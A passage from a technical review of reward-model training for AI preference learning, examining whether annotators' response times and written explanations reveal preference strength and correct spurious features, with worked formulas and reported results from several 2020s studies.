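For a more realistic test, they used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that people had requested from image generators. The corrected loss again gave the lowest errors. The images were real, but the choices and response times were simulated. An existing reward model, PickScore, supplied the "true" value of each image, and a drift-diffusion simulation turned the differences in value into choices and times. The experiment shows that the loss works with complicated inputs when annotators behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but it doesn't test whether real annotators behave that way.

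### Ranking comparisons by speed

The method in *ResponseRank* makes a much weaker assumption, that within a group of similar comparisons, faster choices tend to express stronger preferences. The developer first sorts comparisons into groups, for example by annotator or by the length of the answers. This avoids comparing a slow reader's response times with a fast reader's, or the time taken to choose between two essays with the time taken to choose between two sentences.

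Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy with a score of zero at the bottom. Each comparison's score *s* is the reward model's value for the chosen answer minus its value for the rejected one. Training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under a standard formula for rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the places from the top down. The probability that a comparison takes the next place is

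exp(*s*) / sum of exp(*s*) over everything not yet placed.

Suppose one annotator chose between two recipes in 10 seconds and between two poems in 30. If the reward model scores the recipes at 2 and the poems at 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking is

[7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65 + 1)] × [1.65 / (1.65 + 1)] = 46%.

If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 14 percent, so training tends to assign the larger gap to the faster choice. An ordinary logit model gives the pair of choices a probability of 55 percent either way. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the logit model, so developers can mix comparisons that have response times with older ones that don't.

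The researchers first tested the method on simulated choices and response times, with a different speed for each group of comparisons. The method needed only 61 to 83 percent as much data to match an ordinary logit model. Most of this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the times, so it came mainly from the times rather than the ranking procedure. A rival method that used a fixed formula to convert times into preference strengths did worse than ignoring times, because it treated annotators who were simply fast as having strong preferences.

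The researchers then tried real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations per comparison. They grouped the times by annotator and text length, but the resulting reward model performed poorly. They concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset.

They suggest this is because the recorded times covered more than choosing. Workers also rated how clear their preference was, judged the answers on several qualities and wrote justifications. MultiPref is therefore a poor test of whether the time taken to choose reflects the strength of a preference, though it fairly tests the kind of response times developers are likely to have.

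Other signals worked better with the same method. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed improved accuracy by 3 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It also matched the logit model's final score there with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference clear or slight gained only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. However, measuring agreement costs more than recording response times, because several people have to judge each pair. Like any signal taken from the choices themselves, agreement also can't reveal an error that all the annotators make, such as missing the same wrong dose.

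### Averaging people with different tastes

Most researchers who build reward models, including Sawarni and colleagues, assume that all annotators have the same preferences. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They want to learn the average strength of preference in a group of anonymous annotators, each of whom may contribute only one choice.

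Pooled choices can't reveal this average. Suppose everyone has a boundary of 1, but 70 percent of annotators mildly prefer answer A, with a drift of 1, and 30 percent strongly prefer B, with a drift of −3. The average drift is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so on average the group prefers B. But A wins 62 percent of the choices, as it would if everyone had the same slight preference for A.

| Population | Average drift | Choose A | Mean time of A choices | Mean time of B choices |
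|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 1, 30% at −3 | −0.2 | 62% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Everyone at 0.24 | 0.24 | 62% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

We can tell the two populations apart by their response times, because in the first one the people who choose B do so much faster. But dividing the mean choice by the mean time in the first population gives 0.235 / 0.633 = 0.37, which has the wrong sign and is further from the truth than the estimate from choices alone. The ratio works only for one person or for people who are all alike.

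Echenique and colleagues instead give each choice a weight that depends on its time, and average the weighted choices. For a boundary *b*, the weight is

*w*(*t*) = Σ (*c*²/*t* − 1) × exp(−*c*²/2*t*) / Σ ±*c* × exp(−*c*²/2*t*),

where *c* runs through *b*, 3*b*, 5*b* and so on, and the signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. With a boundary of 1, a choice made in 0.2 units of time has a weight of 4, one made in 0.5 units a weight of 1, and one made in a full unit a weight of only 0.16. Per 100 choices in the first population, the 62 for A contribute about 81 and the 38 for B about −101, which gives the correct average of −0.2.

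They prove that this is the only smooth weighting that gives the right answer for every drift, so the large weights on very fast choices are unavoidable. A choice made in 0.05 units has a weight of 19, which means a few hasty clicks can outweigh many careful judgments.

The boundary must also be estimated from the data, and Echenique and colleagues do this using the frequency of very fast choices. Drift has little effect over a very short time, so evidence can reach a distant boundary that quickly only through an improbable run of noise. The further away the boundary is, the rarer very fast choices are. With enough data, their frequency identifies the boundary, and the weights then identify the average preference.

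In simulations, the error of a choice-only method stopped shrinking even as more choices were added, while the error of the new method kept falling. The researchers also tested both methods on data from an experiment on immediate and delayed payments that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan had analyzed in 2025. They pooled 13,793 choices by 98 participants and removed the information about who had made each one. The target was the average of the weights on money and delay that a logit model estimated separately for each participant. On a scale where 1 means that the pooled estimate points in the same direction as the target, the choice-only method leveled off at about 0.994, and the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices.

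Both figures are close to 1, but the first corresponds to an error of about six degrees and the second to less than four. The target itself is questionable, however, because a logit model mixes strength of preference with caution, so the target gives cautious people more influence. The experiment shows that response times help recover an average over individuals from anonymous data, but not that they put different people's strengths of preference on a common scale.

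Whether the average drift is the right aim is also a moral question. It is a utilitarian standard, under which 30 people who care a lot can outweigh 70 who care a little, whereas a majority vote would pick A. Echenique and colleagues argue that measuring strength of preference offers a way around Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem no longer applies if we can compare how much different people gain or lose, but the result then depends on how good that comparison is.

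### What a shared boundary assumes

Echenique and colleagues make people comparable by assuming that all annotators have the same boundary. If the boundaries differ, the estimate converges to the lowest one in the group, because the least cautious people make the fastest choices.

Suppose half the annotators are cautious, with a boundary of 2, and prefer A with a drift of 1. The other half are hasty, with a boundary of 1, and prefer B with a drift of −0.5. The true average drift is 0.25, in favor of A. With enough data, the method will estimate a boundary of 1 for both groups and treat the cautious group's long deliberation as a sign of near-indifference. It will then estimate that group's drift at about 0.14 instead of 1, which makes the overall estimate −0.18, in favor of B.

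Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can cause error. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group a developer can observe, such as people doing the same task or using the same interface. If the boundaries within a group differ only slightly, the error should be small. But caution also varies among people doing the same task, and measuring each person's caution requires several choices from that person, linked by an identifier. The method would then lose much of its appeal, which is that it needs only one anonymous choice per person.

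As with Ines and Karl, even a perfect estimate of everyone's boundary wouldn't let us tell whether a larger drift means that a person cares more or only that her evidence is less noisy. The method assigns everyone the same amount of noise, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This may be a fair way to count people, as one person, one vote is, but the response times don't justify it.

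### Adapting to a person the model hasn't seen

A developer could have a reward model adapt to each person instead of averaging everyone's preferences. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a model a few of one person's comparisons and have it predict her next choice without further training. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, which can pick up a pattern from examples in its input.

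The theory concerns a very simple transformer that summarizes a person by averaging her choices, each multiplied by the difference in features between the two options. This average levels off as her preferences get stronger, much as the share of choices for the better option does. The transformer then applies a fixed linear rule to the average, and that rule can be right for the people it was trained on but not for everyone. Dividing mean choices by mean response times removes the levelling off, so one linear rule works for everyone.

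Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformers, but their proof doesn't support such a broad claim. In their own model, an ordinary logistic regression on enough of a new person's choices would recover her preferences exactly, so the choices contain enough information and the obstacle is the linear rule. The time-based method also averages over several annotators who have the same preferences and answer the same questions, so the developer has to know in advance whose preferences match.

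| Test, accuracy of predicted choices | Choices only, familiar people | Choices only, new people | With times, familiar people | With times, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simple transformer | 94% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 93% | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 4 examples | 61% | 58% | 63% | 61% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | 68% | 63% | 71% | 71% |

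GPT-2 is a small language model from 2019. In the simulations, response times improved accuracy a lot for new people but slightly reduced it for familiar ones. The food data come from a lab experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods and received a random food from the pair they chose. With 16 examples, response times improved predictions for new people in this experiment by about 7 percentage points, so the benefit isn't limited to simulated decision-makers. But the model also used each participant's own ratings of the foods, and people don't rate a chatbot's answers in advance.

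### Simulated, laboratory and real annotation times

The evidence gets weaker the closer the tests come to ordinary annotation work.

| Method | Simulated times | Laboratory times | Real annotation times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fewer wrong favorites, in simulations using human data | – | – |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Lower error, including on real images | – | – |
| *ResponseRank* | Matched the logit model with 61–83% of the data | – | No useful signal in MultiPref |
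| Echenique and colleagues | Error kept falling as data grew | Closer to the average participant | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Much better for new people | Better for new people | – |

Most of the simulations generated response times from a drift-diffusion model, which most of the methods also assume. Only *ResponseRank* deliberately varied how the simulated times were generated, and its advantage was smallest with drift-diffusion times, which were the noisiest. The two laboratory tests involved payments and food, where people can take in both options within seconds, unlike when they compare two long answers.

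### Reading time, interruptions and pay

An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs 150 seconds to read two answers of 300 words each. If strength of preference changes her decision time by only a few seconds, a 10 percent difference in the length of the answers will hide it. Sawarni and colleagues show that misjudging reading time has only a second-order effect on their estimates, so small errors matter little. The errors may be small for images, but they note that with text, this time may depend on what the annotator has to read.

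Echenique and colleagues can estimate a reading time that is the same for everybody. They have to, because otherwise their boundary estimate grows without limit as data accumulate. They leave variation in reading time between people to future work. For long answers, they suggest adding a length feature to the drift. But this feature pushes the drift towards one of the answers, whereas more reading should slow the annotator down whichever answer she prefers.

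A developer could instead time reading and choosing separately, for example by showing the buttons only after the annotator says she has finished reading the answers. But she may decide while still reading. The time from the buttons appearing to her click would then measure only how long she takes to click, so a strong preference would look the same as a weak one.

Interruptions affect the methods differently. If an annotator makes 100 choices of 10 seconds each, but answers the phone for ten minutes during one of them, her mean time rises from 10 to about 16 seconds. Any method that divides by the mean will then underestimate the strength of her preferences by more than a third. Sawarni and colleagues reduce this error by capping long times. The weights that Echenique and colleagues use give a very slow choice almost no influence, so an interruption mostly wastes a label. In *ResponseRank*,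 the interrupted comparison drops to the bottom of its group, whether the call lasted one minute or ten.

Very fast choices are harder to handle. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (Wang and Zaman, 2016) compares 42 students who took online polls under supervision with 164 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who took them unsupervised. Both groups picked their favorites from pairs of items such as movies, mathematicians and landmarks. The workers took 2.11 seconds per choice and the students 3.18, yet the workers' choices were closer to an even split. The less popular item in a pair won 30 percent of the time among workers and 21 percent among students.

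If faster answers meant stronger preferences, the workers' choices should have been more one-sided than the students'. Wang and Zaman conclude that the workers were less engaged, although everyone in the data had passed checks on attention and on recognizing the items. Differences in taste could explain some of the even splits, but not the workers' speed. The workers may have been a more varied group, and they also took two polls that the students didn't. Within each group, close pairs still took longer, though the relation was weaker among the workers. Response times can therefore be informative within a group even when comparing them between groups is misleading.

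Pay could produce the same pattern, because an annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to lower her boundary. If her drift is 1 and she lowers her boundary from 1 to 0.5, her mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.23, and she picks the better answer 73 percent of the time instead of 88. Her mean choice divided by her mean time doubles, so she appears to care twice as much, although her judgments are less accurate. A developer could check for this by paying some annotators by the hour and others per comparison for the same pairs.

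Some fast choices may express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers with no preference behind them, and that developers lack tools to tell these apart. All the methods above assume that a preference exists and that response time can reveal its strength. If an annotator clicks on the left answer just to get to the next task, her short response time would make her look very sure. Repeating a few comparisons with the answers in the opposite order would reveal this, but only if the developer can tell that the same person made both choices.

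### Privacy and existing datasets

Logging an annotator's response times collects information about her without her noticing. Wang and Zaman propose using response times to sort users by how engaged they are, for example to target advertising. An employer could similarly use them to rank workers by diligence, even if it collected their response times only to train a reward model.

The methods require different amounts of information about who made each choice. Echenique and colleagues' method needs no identifiers, as long as everyone shares a boundary. *ResponseRank* needs identifiers to group comparisons by annotator, but the developer can delete the identifiers before training. Checking for haste or estimating individual boundaries requires longer records of the same person. Developers who do more to protect annotators' anonymity therefore have to assume more about how alike the annotators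 are.

Few datasets would allow a proper test of whether response times reveal how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another. Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the standard preference datasets for language models did not yet log response times. MultiPref is an exception, but its times cover the whole annotation form. A suitable dataset would have to record when the answers appeared and when the annotator chose, before she filled in anything else. It would also need a separate measure of preference strength, such as how often the same annotator makes the same choice when she sees the pair again.

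## Adding written explanations to AI preference learning

A response time may show how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, but not what she likes about it. Suppose she picks the friendlier of two answers, which also gives the right drug dose. A reward model can reproduce her choice by rewarding correct doses, friendliness or both. If most correct answers in the training data are also friendly, the model may learn mainly to reward friendliness, which is easier to detect. It will then give a high score to a friendly answer with the wrong dose. Asking the annotator for her reason might prevent this.

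### How much a reason is worth

Suppose the developer initially thinks it equally likely that the dose mattered to her choice and that it didn't. Annotators mention the dose with probability 0.7 if it mattered and 0.2 if it didn't. If she mentions it, Bayes' rule gives

P(dose mattered) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.78.

The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 3.5. It can differ a lot between people who write in different ways.

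| Annotator | Mentions dose if it mattered | Mentions dose if it didn't | P(mattered) if she mentions it | P(mattered) if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| Lists everything | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Writes very little | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Mentions it regardless | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats such differences in style, including the length of explanations and the use of words like "because", as stable traits of individual annotators, so a developer may need separate probabilities for each person. The last row is the most worrying because people often defend a choice with whatever reason sounds plausible, and when that happens an annotator's explanation adds nothing, even if it is sincere.

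### Treating a reason as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to work out such probabilities. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen that over letting it continue. A grounding function *ψ* converts each option into robot behavior, which has a reward *r*. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is

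P(*c*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / sum of the same expression over all options,

where *β* measures how reliably she chooses better options. When she compares two answers, *ψ* leaves them unchanged and the formula is the logit model. When she gives an instruction, the options are all the things she might have said, and the formula uses the average reward of the behavior that fits each one.

Jeon and colleagues discuss instructions rather than explanations of past choices, but a developer could treat a reason as an instruction to produce more answers like the chosen one. Suppose answers with correct doses are worth 2 to the annotator on average, brief answers 1 and friendly answers 0. If *β* is 1, she mentions the dose 67 percent of the time. If brief answers are instead worth 2 and answers with correct doses 1, she mentions it only 24 percent of the time. These figures are close to the 0.7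 and 0.2 above, but they assume that she tends to pick the reason that would guide the machine best, rather than the one that sounds most respectable.

The result also depends on what else she could have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who makes wrong assumptions about these unobserved alternatives may draw worse conclusions about the reward.

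Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This requires the signals to be independent once the reward is known, which is doubtful for a choice and the reason given for it. Suppose a choice alone makes it 73 percent likely that the chosen answer is better for the annotator. If her written reason were independent evidence, and 3.5 times as likely when the chosen answer is better than when it is worse, the probability would rise to 90 percent. But if she would have defended either answer equally well, it should stay at 73 percent. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of people can learn a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

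### Learning from what people leave out

An early method also uses the features people don't mention. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask a person to compare two items overall and feature by feature, and to describe which features mattered. They assume the other features were irrelevant to this choice, and create extra training examples by swapping those features between the items. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions only color, one choice becomes 32 training examples.

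In simulations, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a standard reward model, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better with real people's descriptions of which flights they should book, which GPT-4 converted into lists of features. A study with 36 people choosing mushrooms gave similar results. But the researchers had given participants scoring rules and trained them to calculate which mushroom was better. The study therefore shows that people can communicate an assigned preference, but it doesn't test whether their explanations reveal or correct distortions in their own choices.

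Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant could make a distortion worse. Suppose an annotator picks a friendly answer with the right dose over a curt one with the wrong dose, and mentions only friendliness because she never checked the doses. A method that treats dose as irrelevant could then swap the doses and keep her preference, creating a training example in which a friendly answer with the wrong dose beats a curt answer with the right one. Training on such examples will teach the reward model that doses don't matter.

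The developer could instead treat her silence as a reason to ask her again. If half of annotators check the doses, and 70 percent of those who check mention them, there is a 77 percent chance that an annotator who doesn't mention them didn't check. It could then show her the two doses and let her reconsider.

### Separating size from color

A reward model can be misled when two features always occur together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, choices alone can't show whether size or color matters. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, uses the stated reason for a choice to separate the two.

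A neural network converts each clip of robot behavior into a list of numbers, *φ*. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, converts the task description into another list, *θ*, and the reason into a third, *ψ* (no relation to Jeon's function). The reward is the product *φ*·*θ*. ReCouPLe splits *φ* into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

*φ*₁ = (*φ*·*ψ* / |*ψ*|²) × *ψ*

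*φ*₂ = *φ* − *φ*₁

This also splits the reward into two parts, *r*₁ = *φ*₁·*θ* and *r*₂ = *φ*₂·*θ*. Training applies the logit model to *r*₁ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice, and penalizes the squared difference in *r*₂ between the two clips. Another term keeps *r*₁ from making up the whole reward.

For example, suppose the larger box leads by 0.4 in *r*₁ because of its size and by 1.0 in *r*₂ because of its color. An ordinary logit model adds these to get 1.4 and gives the observed choice a probability of 80 percent. Swapping the colors changes the total to −0.6, so the model predicts that the smaller box is more likely to be chosen. ReCouPLe calculates the probability from the 0.4 alone, which gives 60 percent, and adds a penalty for the 1.0. Training therefore increases the lead from size and shrinks the lead from color. A looser version allows a difference in *r*₂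 but encourages a larger one in *r*₁.

The main experiments used simulated robots that had to pick, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and blue for placing and pushing. Varying the color across tasks matters because the phrase "the cube is larger" doesn't show a network what size looks like. With only one task, the network could presumably use the direction for that reason to represent color and still fit every choice.

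The researchers compared ReCouPLe with a logit model trained without reasons on all the tasks, and with an adaptation of Peng's method that trains a separate score for the stated reason. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct clip. The first four rows use swapped colors, and the last row uses a different set of tasks.

| Test | No reasons | Separate reason score | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, looser |
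|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, two training tasks | 60% | 62% | 82% | 63% |
| Place, two training tasks | 82% | 80% | 94% | 81% |
| Pick from images, two training tasks | 17% | 29% | 71% | 43% |
| Pick from images, four training tasks | 53% | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| New task without training comparisons | 55% | 55% | 66% | 63% |

With the original colors, every method in the first two rows scored at least 94 percent. The 17 percent in the third row is far below chance, so that model must have relied on color. In the first test, strict ReCouPLe reached 73 percent with 200 comparisons per task, while the model without reasons reached only 69 percent with 2,000, so reasons did more than speed up learning. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, ReCouPLe still reached 78 percent.

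However, a computer generated all the choices and reasons. In the cube tasks, the reason was always true. In the other tasks, the simulated annotator was more likely to cite a feature the more it had contributed to the choice, which is the assumption that research on stated reasons calls into question. The simulated choices were also always based on the correct goal, so color misled only the reward model.

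A written explanation could mislead the reward model if the annotator's choice is distorted. Suppose an annotator picks an answer because it is longer but wrongly explains that it is more accurate. ReCouPLe would train the reward model to score the longer answer higher on accuracy, so the model might learn to mistake length for accuracy. Before training on the explanation, a developer would have to check that it is true of the two answers.

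### Reasons from people who watched a robot

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used real people's reasons to train a simulated off-road robot. People picked the better route in each of 350 pairs and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

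The researchers also tried a penalty on rewards that were large or changed abruptly, a common way to stabilize a model trained on little data. The table shows results for the larger of two weights on the learned reward. Three raters compared the routes without knowing which model had produced them.

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Raters' preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65% | 23% |
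| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 73% | 80% |

Reasons made a large difference to the raters, but the penalty alone did at least as well. Predicting the reasons may therefore have helped mainly by stabilizing the model. The researchers could test this by shuffling the reasons between comparisons. If shuffled reasons helped just as much, their content wasn't responsible for the improvement.

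### Human critiques in language-model training

Many recent reward models for language models write a critique of two answers before picking one. Developers usually train them only to pick the same answer as the annotator. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so training can also reward bad critiques.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that leading models gave flawed critiques for 20 to 30 percent of their correct picks. Using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their choices, they gave a model a bonus when its main points resembled those in the human explanations. Human critiques seem to contain information that a strong model lacks. On 49 critiques the researchers had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73 percent correctly by itself and 92 percent when it compared the critiques'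 main points with a human critique.

The bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, from an average of 61.6 percent to 63.4. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8, but this doesn't match its own seven scores.)

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the HelpSteer3 explanations into separate points and used a language model to match them with the reward model's points. The training reward is

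reward = match with human reasons × correct pick,

where a correct pick counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Compared with training on picks alone, this raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 76.8 to 82.9 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. One of these benchmarks tests whether a model can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style.

The model reproduced 25 percent of the human reasons before training, 21 percent after training on picks alone, and 37 percent after training with the new reward. On creative writing, where other annotators had written the explanations, the new reward raised the share only from 24 to 25 percent. The model may therefore have learned partly what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention, though its benchmark gains suggest that it also learned something more general.

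A later comparison found less benefit from both methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained reward models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques. Their own method converts the critiques into checklists and trains a second model to write checklists for the other 48,000 comparisons. The reward model then receives extra reward for correctly covering the points on the checklist.

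| Training method | Average accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks alone | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Matching separate reasons | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Bonus for similar critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The second method could use only the 12,000 comparisons with critiques, a fifth of the data, yet it nearly matched training on picks alone. This could mean that critiques make learning faster, but the researchers didn't train a model on only the picks from those 12,000 comparisons. Checklists did about three percentage points better than picks alone, which suggests that how developers use critiques matters as much as having them.

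None of the three methods rewards a good critique if it disagrees with the annotator's choice. For example, if the annotator chose an answer without noticing that it gave the wrong dose, a reward model that detects the error and picks the other answer gets no reward. The methods can stop a model from reaching the annotator's choice by a shortcut, but they train it to treat that choice as correct.

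### Explanations written by models

Because human critiques are expensive, some developers have a language model write the reasons instead. *RationalRewards* (2026) starts with 80,000 image comparisons in which people recorded only their preferences. A model writes a rationale for each human choice, and about 72 percent of the rationales pass a test of whether they predict it. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) has a model such as GPT-4o infer which features of an answer, like clarity or tone, led the annotator to prefer it.

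Such rationales can help a reward model use what the larger model has learned about good answers. But the larger model is given only the prompt, the answers and the choice, so it has no record of what the annotator noticed. If she chose an answer with the wrong dose because it was friendly, the model may generate a plausible medical reason for her choice. Testing whether the reason predicts the choice won't reveal this error.

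### Testing whether reasons correct a distortion

None of these studies used real annotators whose choices the researchers knew to be distorted. The evidence that reasons can stop a reward model from learning the wrong feature comes mainly from simulations. The language-model studies found better accuracy but did not show that annotators' errors caused the original problem.

A direct test could use pairs of medical answers in which researchers have planted a wrong dose in the friendlier answer. Annotators would choose an answer and explain why. The researchers would train one reward model on the choices alone, one on the choices and reasons, and one on the choices and shuffled reasons, then test all three on new pairs with known errors. If only the model trained on the real reasons learned to reject wrong doses that annotators had accepted, the reasons would have corrected a distortion. Reaching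 the same accuracy with fewer comparisons would show only that the reasons sped up learning.

Written reasons might pass this test in some cases and fail it in others. If an annotator writes "I didn't check the dose", the developer has grounds for discounting her choice. But if she chooses the wrong answer and writes "the medical advice is better", her explanation makes that answer look more trustworthy.

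### Cost, vagueness and the effect of asking

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets don't include them. Results with ReCouPLe and checklists suggest that developers can reduce the cost by collecting reasons for only some comparisons. In Peng's mushroom study, people who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than people who only made choices. But each group had only 12 people, and they were working from simple scoring rules. Explaining a preference between two long answers could easily take more time.

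Vague reasons are hard to use in training. To build its benchmark, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* discards generic remarks and keeps only explanations with three to seven concrete points. Its creative-writing test also leaves out 143 of 350 cases because annotators disagreed. These filters make scoring more reliable, but an annotator who writes "it just reads better" may be accurately describing why she chose a poem. Discarding her remark favors reasons that are easy to put into words. Analyzing jams seems to have had a similar effect in Wilson and Schooler's experiment.

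Asking for reasons may also change the choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on annotation as evidence that people evaluate answers more carefully when they have to explain their choices. An annotator who expects to justify her choice may check the dose. She may also give too little weight to a pleasant tone because accuracy is easier to defend. A developer could test for both effects by asking a random half of annotators for reasons and comparing the two groups' choices, both on pairs with planted errors and on pairs that differ only in style.

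Asking annotators to explain a choice only after they make it keeps the request from influencing the choice, at least until they learn to expect it. But annotators asked afterward may defend whatever they picked, as people did in the choice-blindness experiment, so it would help to have some of them think aloud while they read.
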